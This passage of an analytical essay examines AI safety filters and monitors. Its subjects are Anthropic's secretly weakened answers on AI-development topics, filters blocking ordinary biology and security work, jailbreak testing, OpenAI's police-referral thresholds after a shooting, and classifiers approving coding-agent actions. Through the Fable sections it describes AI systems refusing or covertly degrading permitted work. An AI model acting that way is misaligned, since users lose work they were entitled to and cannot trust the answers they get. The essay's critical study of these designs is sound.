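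But secrecy did harm that the 0.03% figure didn't measure. Mowshowitz argued that a visible filter that fired ten times as often would do less damage, because far more people would worry about secret sabotage than would ever experience it. Whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, a user would have to wonder whether Fable had deliberately weakened it. Researchers might unknowingly build on a bad answer, whereas a visible fallback at least lets them take the question to another model.

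Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim of "very few false positives" either, because wrongly flagged users would have had nothing to report. Secrecy also probably works worst against the people Anthropic was most worried about. A well-funded rival company could compare Fable's answers with results it already knew, which a graduate student probably could not do.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects in ways users can't see. But this training normally affects everyone who asks the same thing, whereas Anthropic's safeguard would have given some customers a worse model than others got under the same name and at the same price.

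The restriction remains, and Anthropic's help page still lists a "narrow set" of AI development tasks that go to Opus, including the design of specialised chips. The company has not replaced the old estimate of 0.03% with a published figure for how often the visible version triggers.

### Two rounds of loosening

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days after the launch, because of a US export-control order. Anthropic later restored them.

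Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August. The new rules let Fable answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules still went to Opus, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The resulting 85% drop in biology fallbacks was a drop in how often the filter fired, though Data Science Dojo misreported it as a drop in false positives. Some of the fall came from new rules that allow more, and some from a classifier that had become better at applying them. Anthropic described both changes but did not say how much each contributed. If diversions of the hospital researchers' questions had also fallen by 85%, the new filter would have diverted about 36 of the 500 instead of 243. The true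 number may well be lower, because the rewrite targeted this kind of question.

The hacking filter changed on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the company said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The new model is allowed to look for flaws in software but not to write programs that exploit them. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) still go to Opus.

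Here too, part of the improvement comes from a change in the rule. A filter that stops blocking searches for software flaws will intervene less often even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Kelly reports the 60% both as a fall in interventions and as a fall in false positives. Both could be true if nearly all the earlier interventions were false positives, as one would expect when few requests are harmful. Both could also be true if the filter now stops 60% fewer harmful requests, which would be much worse.

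Kelly works for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, and so has a commercial reason to say that customers shouldn't rely on Anthropic's. But the practical complaint is fair, because a business that had counted on Fable refusing to analyse the security of its code lost that protection overnight, without changing anything itself.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction the same week. Its new model, Astra, was the first the company had placed at the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its own safety framework. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and Anthropic had taken much the same approach in June. But the consequence for a blocked user could be harsher with Astra, because when OpenAI's system pauses a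 task in a product built on the model, the task stops, possibly after the agent has done half the work.

Both times Anthropic loosened Fable's filters, it published the size of the change but not the error rates before and after. Outsiders don't know what share of harmless requests the filters block, what share of harmful ones they miss, or how many flags are correct. Anthropic's help page says false positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, which implies the rate is higher for hacking. It gives no numbers. In August the company said only that it had checked that the new biology filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

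The closest figure to a published miss rate comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Fable's filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps, but these attacks were undisguised. For disguised attacks, Anthropic reported that outsiders seeking a reward had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that works on nearly any request, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

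Without the missing rates, nobody outside Anthropic can work out how many users it is willing to block wrongly to stop one dangerous request. Publishing exact thresholds might help attackers, but disclosing that, say, 3% of harmless biology questions go to Opus probably wouldn't, since anyone can estimate that rate by asking a few hundred questions, as the hospital researchers did.

### Trusted access

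Trusted access programmes give vetted users a version of the model with certain filters relaxed or removed. They address the main weakness of a dual-use filter, which is that the text of a request often can't show whether the person asking is a defender or a criminal. But the vetting rules are a second layer of policy, because they determine who may ask as well as what people may ask.

At launch, Anthropic planned three versions of one model. The public got Fable 5 with every filter on. Members of Project Glasswing, the group of software defenders and infrastructure companies that already had Mythos Preview, got Mythos 5 with the hacking filters off. A few researchers from life science organisations would get a version with the biology and chemistry filters off but the hacking filters on. Anthropic said it would expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. By September,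 the Mythos 5.1 programmes were open only to a set of US organisations, according to Kelly. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program now offers professionals in the field several Claude models with looser biology filters.

Security workers outside these groups can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, describes the program's terms. Claude Code had found a small security flaw in the engineer's own product, and then a filter stopped the work. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to submit a passport or identity card, wait several working days, and give up any arrangement that stopped Anthropic from storing the company's data, with no guarantee of approval.

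Approval wouldn't have solved the whole problem either. Anthropic's help page describes the programme as being for Opus, so an approved defender gets fewer blocks on the weaker model but still can't use the full abilities of the stronger one.

The engineer turned to GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and run. It confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the repair. The post argues that filters like Anthropic's only hold back honest people, since criminals can use such models too. That seems right for this flaw, because blocking Claude protected nobody when a freely available model could do the same job. The argument is weaker for the work that worries Anthropic most, where Mythos-class models can do things that freely available ones can't, so a filter that covers both kinds of work may still be valuable there.

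Anthropic's data storage rules exclude another group of users. The company keeps everything customers send to Fable or Mythos for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had stricter arrangements. It says it needs the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives, and that it won't train models on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because doing so would have meant handing over its secret questions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business customers that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become closely related. According to Data Science Dojo, a new arrangement let some organisations avoid the storage from September by running the safety monitoring in cloud systems they control. This option probably helps banks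 more than very small security firms.

The people most likely to be left out are therefore independent researchers, small companies, students and anyone outside the United States. Many of them may have good reasons for asking. Meta's cross-check programme had a similar effect in 2023, when only selected accounts could post footage of the hostages, though Anthropic at least tells people that its programmes exist.

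Being excluded may also matter more over time. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of the company's own drug design work about ten times faster. If outside laboratories see even a fraction of that gain, a biologist at an approved company will have a large advantage over one at a university without access, and Anthropic's rules about who gets access will affect who makes discoveries.

### Did anyone decide these settings?

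Anthropic's best defence is that the realistic alternative to releasing Fable 5 with strict filters was to release it later. The company estimated that better biology filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. During that time everyone would have used Opus for everything, instead of only when a filter fired. Mowshowitz described the choice as falling back to Opus 5% of the time or 100% of the time. On this view, a cancer patient whose question went to Opus in June got the same answer they would have got in May, while programmers got better answers from Fable 5.

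This is a strong argument for the strict launch settings, and Anthropic did loosen them within three months. It doesn't justify the hidden safeguard, since a user who got a secretly weakened answer might have been better off choosing Opus. It also doesn't settle who should get exemptions. The argument weakens the longer a filter stays in place, because the comparison with a delayed release holds only for as long as the delay would have lasted.

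The three-part test gives different results for different settings. The hidden safeguard caused the most anger, but it is a poor example of a policy without a policymaker, because it affected few people directly and Anthropic designed it deliberately and defended it in writing. Anthropic's terms did leave the details open. They forbid customers to build competing models, but the safeguard targeted whole topics that an academic might study for other reasons. The main problem was that people couldn't tell when the safeguard was affecting them. They could object only because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card.

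The block on "What is protein?" was closer to an accident than a policy. Anthropic chose to block most of biology, but probably nobody meant to withhold a definition found in school textbooks, and the block disappeared within days.

The lack of a fallback in other companies' products fits the test better. If the tutoring company that never opens its settings page had built on Fable 5 in June, a pupil who asked about viruses might have got an error message, while in Anthropic's own app the pupil would have got an answer from Opus.

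## What changes when a monitor can report people or approve actions?

At worst, Fable 5's filters could withhold an answer or pass the question to a weaker model. A monitor can get a user's account closed, their parent alerted or the police sent to their home. These consequences affect the person rather than a single request, and rephrasing the question won't undo them. Some AI companies also let classifiers approve actions that a user would otherwise have to authorise, such as running a command on the user's computer.

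### Two thresholds with people in between

A monitor that can lead to people being reported has at least two thresholds. The first, usually a score, determines which conversations staff read. The second, usually a phrase that staff have to interpret, determines what happens to the user. Errors at the two thresholds have very different consequences. If the score flags a crime novelist, a reviewer wastes a few minutes and a stranger reads part of a private draft. If the reviewer then misjudges the case, the novelist may have to explain the plot to a police officer.

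ChatGPT has more than two such points, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

| Stage | Who decides | Standard that OpenAI has described |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms | Signals of a possible violation |
| First review | Trained staff | Whether the user broke the rules or may carry out violence |
| Deeper investigation | OpenAI, using "structured criteria" | Signs of potentially serious harm in the real world |
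| Report to the police | OpenAI, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts in hard cases | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

The post doesn't include the scores that trigger a flag or the structured criteria. A user can appeal a ban, but an appeal against a report to the police would come too late to matter much, because the police would already have the information.

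The last row of the table is a private company's rule about a public matter, when the state learns that somebody may be dangerous. The rules are stricter when the police request the information. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, officials need valid legal process to get a user's data, unless OpenAI believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. When OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative, its staff decide whether the danger is great enough, and no judge has to agree beforehand.

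### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and younger brother, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Six of the eight were children, according to The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

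OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account more than seven months before the shooting. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, 16 days after it (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's standard for a report, so the company did not tell the police. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account and gave it to the police.

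On this account, the automated part of the monitor worked. It picked out a dangerous person from hundreds of millions of users, and a human read the conversation. The reviewers may also have applied their standard correctly, since an attack more than seven months away is hardly imminent. A different rule about contacting the police might have helped where a more accurate classifier would not. Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting, but it would have let the police decide what to do next, and they have powers that OpenAI lacks, such as visiting the home.

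The rule treated violence mainly as a misuse of OpenAI's product. Closing an account deals with that misuse but doesn't address what the person might do afterwards. OpenAI still handles most enforcement, including bans for violence, directly with the user, according to its April post.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Staff can now consider a risk imminent even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

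OpenAI's old standard was "credible and imminent planning", and the one it published in April was "imminent and credible risk". The change from "planning" to "risk" matters because a person can pose a risk without having shown anyone a plan. Together, the new wording and the flexible criteria reverse the outcome of the best-known case that OpenAI's reviewers have handled.

O'Leary dated OpenAI's work with experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so the company had probably begun to loosen them before the shooting. The letter doesn't give the date the new criteria took effect or indicate whether staff applied them to accounts OpenAI had already banned. If they took effect before February, reviewing old cases might have led to a report in time. Monitors normally apply a new threshold only to new activity, so someone has to decide to review the old cases.

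Elected politicians had some influence over what followed, but they exerted it through a meeting rather than a law or regulation. The letter came two days after a meeting with Solomon and three other ministers. At their request, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It also promised to develop its criteria further with the Canadian government and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. Parliament had not voted on the standard, and Canadians still couldn't find out exactly when OpenAI might report a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

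### More than 200 reports to the police

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria increased reporting. The company also didn't disclose which countries' police received the reports, how many led to an arrest, or how many conversations staff had reviewed to find them.

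For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests. So OpenAI reported users to the police on its own initiative more often in three months than governments requested content in the previous six. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several users, but it suggests that reports under OpenAI's private standard are now at least as important a route from ChatGPT to the police as legal requests for users' conversations.

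The same page records 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children over those six months. United States law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. The page gives no count for violence, where OpenAI sets its own standard.

Two hundred reports amount to roughly one per million ChatGPT users, or fewer. That total doesn't show how many of the reports were well founded. The monitor may be remarkably precise, or it may have led the police to question up to two hundred innocent people. Even OpenAI may find it hard to know which, because when the police speak to somebody who then does nothing violent, they may have prevented an attack or bothered a harmless person. A failure to report somebody who later kills is much easier to recognise.

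OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

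If the accusation is true, the report may have saved a child's life. The case also shows how far a company's standard can reach, since a decision by staff at an American company led, through two governments, to a man's detention in rural Brazil. The lawyer's complaint is serious too, because a violent remark can mean something different if the chatbot had proposed a story or encouraged the user. (The dates imply that the man's detention began around 20 June, so this report can't be among the 200 that OpenAI counted from July onwards.)

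OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. The first will cover the second half of 2026 and include "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans or error rates. The most useful data would be the number of conversations flagged, read by staff and reported to the police, along with how the police assessed each report.

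The October announcement also included a penalty that the software can impose itself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Losing a chat is a small penalty, so it makes sense to act without waiting for a reviewer. But OpenAI did not define the warning signs, and someone writing about a war or recovering from an assault may also mention violence often.

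### Courts, a privacy office and a bill

Several public bodies are now examining what OpenAI did. Survivors, witnesses and families of the victims have sued in California, alleging negligence. In early September witnesses announced 30 new lawsuits, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced it on 21 September and complained that OpenAI would not give the province the shooter's conversations (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

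A negligence case could create a reporting standard indirectly. To decide whether OpenAI was careless, a court might have to say what a reasonable company would have done with the account in June 2025, and other companies would take note. But courts make such rules slowly and only for the facts of each case. The lawsuits also concern what ChatGPT said to the shooter, so they could succeed or fail without deciding when a company must call the police.

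On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to keep the conversations secret. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. Corley rejected these arguments because the police had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and OpenAI had not shown that the US law applied to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the conversations on 8 December, with narrow redactions, including of passages that give practical guidance on weapons and explosives. Outsiders should then be able to judge for the first time whether OpenAI's reviewers had good reason to conclude that there was no imminent plan.

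OpenAI is also in dispute with British Columbia's privacy office, which ordered it to produce documents for an investigation. The Canadian Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. OpenAI was therefore citing the province's privacy law in California while contesting an order from the province's own privacy regulator. These positions can be consistent, since a company may want to protect users' data and also believe that a regulator has asked for too much. But together they would have allowed OpenAI to withhold both the conversations and the documents.

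Canada's Parliament is considering Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June. The bill would impose a legal duty of care on social media platforms and major AI chatbots and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to approve their safety plans. For chatbots, it includes protocols for intervening in crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Such a protocol could range from displaying a helpline number to calling the police. Neither that article nor the most recent account of the bill mentions a duty to report users to the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out.

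As of 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left. It will consider amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts few changes that the minister, Marc Miller, doesn't want, because the government has a majority. Miller has cited Tumbler Ridge in support of the bill, but the debate has centred on age limits and the definition of hate speech. Parliament could therefore pass the bill and still let OpenAI set its own standard for reporting accounts, even though much of the bill's urgency comes from an account that wasn't reported.

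### Should the law set the reporting threshold?

Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for a legal duty with a lower threshold. A missed attack can kill many people, whereas a mistaken report may lead only to an awkward conversation with an officer. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to care about the number of reports, since too many would frighten customers and too few would bring lawsuits. Legislators could weigh the two errors openly and apply one standard to every company. They could require a report only when staff have read the conversation and banned the user for planning or threatening violence, which would affect far fewer people than sending the police every raw flag.

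The objection from false reports rests on how rare people planning attacks are. Suppose 500 of a service's 500 million users are seriously planning an attack, and its software flags 400 of them and one in every 10,000 of the other users. The table shows what would happen to those flags under two hypothetical review standards.

| What reaches the police | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right |
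|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 400 | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| Cases that pass a low standard | 380 | 2,500 | 13% |
| Cases that pass a high standard | 360 | 500 | 42% |

The reviewers, not the software, provide most of the protection for harmless users. Lowering the reviewers' standard in this example finds 20 more dangerous people and sends the police to 2,000 more harmless ones, or 100 for each dangerous person found. Some people would accept that trade to prevent a school shooting. But officers who learn that seven reports in eight are mistaken may stop treating them as urgent, so the lower standard would protect fewer people than the table suggests.

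A police visit can go badly wrong when the person is in a mental health crisis, and people in crisis are among those most likely to type something alarming. Others may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to lead to the police. That would hurt people who use it to talk themselves out of violence, and it would leave the monitor with less to detect. Having reviewers read conversations is also an intrusion, and it affects every user the software flags, even if nobody calls the police.

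A legal duty could also lead companies to report more than the law requires. If a regulator can fine a company for a missed threat but not for a mistaken report, the safest policy is to report people even in doubtful cases. The companies' lawyers would then apply a lower threshold than the one the legislature wrote. MediaPolicy.ca describes a similar concern about hate speech under Bill C-34, with free-speech advocates fearing that multimillion-dollar fines would make platforms remove too much.

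These objections count more against setting a low threshold than against setting one by law. Parliament could legislate a high threshold, limit what companies hand over, and require them to send the chatbot's replies along with the user's words. It could penalise careless reports as well as missed threats. But it can't yet choose a threshold with much confidence, because OpenAI has not published the error rates it would need.

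Emily Laidlaw, of the University of Calgary, suggested that the heritage committee amend the bill to say expressly that safety plans must cover "content moderation processes and interactive safeguards", among other things. If the Commission read that phrase to include the handling of flagged conversations, it could demand the figures and question a company's standard before Parliament set its own.

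### When the software doesn't know how old someone is

In the ruling on the shooter's conversations, Corley noted that the user had told ChatGPT she was a minor. Since January 2026, OpenAI has also used a classifier to predict whether an account's owner is under 18, based on signals such as how long the account has existed, when the owner is active and how they use it. ChatGPT restricts violent and sexual role play and some other content for users predicted to be under 18.

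For many accounts, the evidence of the user's age is ambiguous, so the treatment they get depends on the default. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) states that when the company isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to the "safer experience". OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* explains that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and admits that asking for identification compromises adults' privacy. OpenAI made this choice openly and defended it, but hasn't revealed how confident the classifier must be to treat someone as an adult, which determines how many adults get the teenagers' version.

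An adult whom the classifier mistakes for a minor must prove their age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says that a prediction can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up. To reverse the prediction, the user sends a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, a verification company, which deletes it within seven days. In January OpenAI promised wrongly classified users that they would "always" have a fast way to do this. The help page now says that availability varies by account. It says adults can verify their age if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but tells people in other situations to check whether the option is available.

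The consequences of misjudging a user's age are growing. In October OpenAI announced that teenagers would get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing they wrote suggested violent intent. A 30-year-old who hunts or is training as a locksmith could lose useful answers because the classifier mistakes them for a teenager based on the hours they use ChatGPT. That adult can complain, but a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to, so complaints will reveal only the first kind of error. OpenAI has not published how often either error occurs.

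Bill C-34 also sets a default. Social media services would have to exclude users under 16 until the Commission approved their safety plans, and the Commission might not be running when the ban took effect. Laidlaw advised Parliament to delay the ban until the Commission can assess the plans. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to check most adults' ages using their search and posting history, so the law would rely on much the same kind of guesswork as ChatGPT. Under the current bill, doubts count against a service, as they do against a user whose age is uncertain. But members of Parliament can question the bill's default in public and change it before it applies to anyone.

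### Classifiers that approve an agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The simplest way to control it is to make it ask the user before doing anything risky. But a long task can produce dozens of requests, and a user who has approved the first 30 may stop reading them. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore offers an "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's proposed actions, and those it labels safe run without the user's approval.

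When a classifier approves a command, the command runs, whereas a chatbot filter that passes a request only lets the user get an answer and decide what to do with it. A harmful command that the classifier misses may delete a folder or send a password to the wrong place, and the person who would otherwise have had to approve the command may never have seen it.

The errors can be frequent. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of which breaks the rules. A classifier with the error rates that Llama Guard 3, a general guardrail model, had in Ray's small test of agents' actions would stop about 18 harmless actions and have roughly a one in seven chance of approving the bad one. A user who let it approve actions to avoid interruptions would still be interrupted often, and might trust the remaining approvals too much. A purpose-built classifier should do better.

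The person who turns the mode on can more fairly be said to have chosen the policy than a ChatGPT user can be said to have chosen OpenAI's reporting standard. The computer is normally theirs, and they can go back to approving each action themselves. But they have agreed to the general idea, not to each judgement about what is safe, which depends on the maker's categories and threshold. An employee may also accept a risk on behalf of an employer or customers who never agreed to it. For example, if the agent can reach a shared database, an employee who turns the mode on lets the classifier decide what the agent may do to other people's records.

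A more cautious design would base approval on whether an action can be undone as well as how likely it is to be harmful. A classifier could approve an edit to a file with a saved copy on fairly weak evidence, because the edit is usually reversible. The agent could ask a person every time before deleting the only copy of a file, spending money or messaging a stranger. The maker would still have to list such irreversible actions, but users could read and object to that list far more easily than they could evaluate a score.

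## Why does no one answer for a filter's decisions?

A filter's settings can go unexamined for years even if no one hides them. Scholars have explained how this happens in welfare offices, courts and social media companies, and some of their explanations fit filters better than others.

### From the official's desk to the programmer's

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that officials who deal directly with the public, such as police officers and welfare workers, make policy as well as carry it out. Written rules never cover every case, so what an applicant gets depends on how these "street-level bureaucrats" fill the gaps.

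*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened when Dutch agencies replaced such officials with computers. Staff at the student grants department once had enormous leeway. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. By the early 1980s, the officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided alone. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

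But somebody had to turn the law into code, which meant defining its vague terms and deciding which databases to connect. For example, the designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into a formula, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system designers, legal staff and IT experts have become the new street-level bureaucrats. They ask who these people answer to and note that the Netherlands never explicitly debated whether it wanted the change.

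They also see considerable advantages in automation. A computer can't see who came by car and treat them differently. Research they cite found that decisions followed the law much better when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the software gave incomplete support, because officials relied on it too heavily. A classifier has a similar advantage over a thousand moderators with different temperaments.

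The comparison with filters has limits, however. Bovens and Zouridis say that computers best handle laws with an "if this, then that" structure, which programmers can translate step by step. A ban on hate speech lacks that structure, so engineers train a classifier on examples instead. Its decisions depend on the labels, the mix of data and even the random seed. As a result, no designer exercises some of the discretion that moderators once had. Benefits agencies may be moving toward similar systems. Ho, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluation as Due Process*, mention a state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that is true, no programmer can explain why the system applies a rule as it does.

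People also keep some discretion. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that it accumulates wherever uncertainty remains about how an algorithm works. OpenAI's reviewers, who decide whether a flagged threat is "imminent", have more power over a user than most street-level officials had.

### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

The best-documented case of programmers changing the law by accident comes from the Colorado Benefits Management System, which helps decide who gets food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Citron's 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process* reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. Some rules were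 too generous, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify.

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. A newspaper reported the problem with the cancer rule in May 2005, and the programmers corrected it in March 2007. In the meantime, staff typed in false information to get the right answers, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's faults. Colorado had tried the software in a few counties for only 20 days before using it statewide, and the contractor had not tested whether the coded rules matched the law.

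*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems of this period mostly to mistakes or inattention. But Citron argues that a programmer who leaves out an exception has in effect made new policy for everyone it covered, without the authority to do so. County workers reviewed the computer's decisions and issued the final ones, but they caught far too few errors because people tend to trust a computer's answer.

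Colorado eventually had to answer for the errors. Residents brought a class action, and in 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million because of mistakes in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) was still finding errors caused by the system, which it said was already out of date when the state bought it. Slashdot's *$400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of Medicaid Benefits* describes a similar 2024 court ruling against Tennessee.

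A filter's errors are harder to establish than those of Colorado's software. Citron could compare the software with the statutes that defined who qualified, and could count the wrong rules from the notes that accompanied each correction. A classifier has no table of rules to read, and the written policy may be too vague to show that a decision violates it. Colorado's errors also cost the federal government money, which gave it a reason to pursue them. Citron calls Colorado a worst case and warns that less dramatic distortions are more likely to stay hidden. A filter that sends cancer questions to a weaker model causes that kind of distortion, since no one loses a benefit or sues.

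### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands" in government. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisited it for machine learning.

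Suppose a pupil asks the tutoring company's chatbot for help with an essay on Hamlet's thoughts of suicide, and the filter blocks the question. At least five groups contributed to that decision.

| Who | What they did | Why they can disown the block |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the harm list | Put suicide and self-harm in one category | They wrote the list to organise tests |
| Labellers | Marked similar passages as unsafe | They followed the guidelines and saw no context |
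| Vendor | Trained the model and chose the default threshold | Customers could have changed the threshold |
| The tutoring company's engineers | Installed the filter with its default settings | They relied on the vendor's expertise |
| The tutoring company's policy staff | Banned messages that encourage self-harm | Their rule allows the essay |

All five excuses may be true. The pupil's teacher could contact each group and get a polite and accurate reply.

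Nissenbaum identified three other barriers to accountability. Developers can treat bugs as inevitable and nobody's fault, people can blame the computer itself, and companies can own software without accepting liability for what it does. Calling a wrongful block a "false positive" sometimes has the same effect as calling an error a "bug". It makes the block sound like an accident, although a company that keeps a safety margin produces many such blocks on purpose.

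The law hasn't settled in advance who is liable for most wrongful blocks, so an injured user has to trace the cause through everyone who contributed to the filter's decision. The number of contributors is only part of the problem. Hundreds of firms contribute to a car, but if the brakes fail, a court can often hold the manufacturer liable without finding out which engineer made the mistake. The problem also shrinks when there are fewer contributors. Anthropic wrote the rules for Fable 5's filters, trained the filters and owned the model, so everyone knew whom to criticise.

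### Buying a filter and its policy

A government agency that buys a machine-learning system usually has no say in how the vendor sets thresholds or balances false positives against false negatives, according to Mulligan and Bamberger. They cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of even the problem their system was supposed to solve. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes a US senator as saying that commercial vendors supplied more than half of federal agencies' AI tools.

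Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of monitoring software that the US Department of Agriculture used to look for fraud in food stamp transactions. In 2002 the department barred several grocery shops that served mainly Muslim East African communities. The software had flagged large purchases made minutes apart, but women from these communities often shopped in twos and threes, and many families without transport bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat for as much as $150. It had also flagged bills for whole-dollar amounts, but customers ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. Whoever built the system had assumed that honest people everywhere shop in much the same way. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choosing between one model for everybody and separate models for different groups is a policy decision.

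US administrative law mostly doesn't cover such decisions when they come with a purchase. Before a federal agency adopts a new rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments, but contracts are exempt. Generally only a losing bidder can challenge the purchase, so a shopkeeper could not use such a challenge to complain that nobody had discussed the threshold. Some local governments may skip even the bidding when they acquire AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*.

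This explanation is convincing for schools, libraries and public agencies, which owe the public reasons for their rules and can overlook those rules when they come with a product they buy. It is less useful for private deployers. The tutoring company never had a duty to consult the public about its filter, so it didn't avoid that duty by buying one.

### What the people in charge can't see

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal, and the person who carries it out the agent. Delegation goes wrong when the agent knows things the principal doesn't and has somewhat different aims. A school board is the principal of its filter vendor, and an AI company's executives are the principals of its safety team. Executives who ask for a filter against biological weapons can easily find out how many test attacks it caught. They are much less likely to hear about wrongful blocks, since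 most users never appeal.

Mulligan and Bamberger give three reasons why buyers can't see inside these systems: vendors keep designs secret, buyers lack the expertise to assess them, and even the engineers may not understand what a complex model has learned. Principal-agent theory explains the first two well but the third poorly, because it assumes that the agent has the information. If nobody has measured a filter's error rate, the vendor can't disclose it, even with better incentives to be honest.

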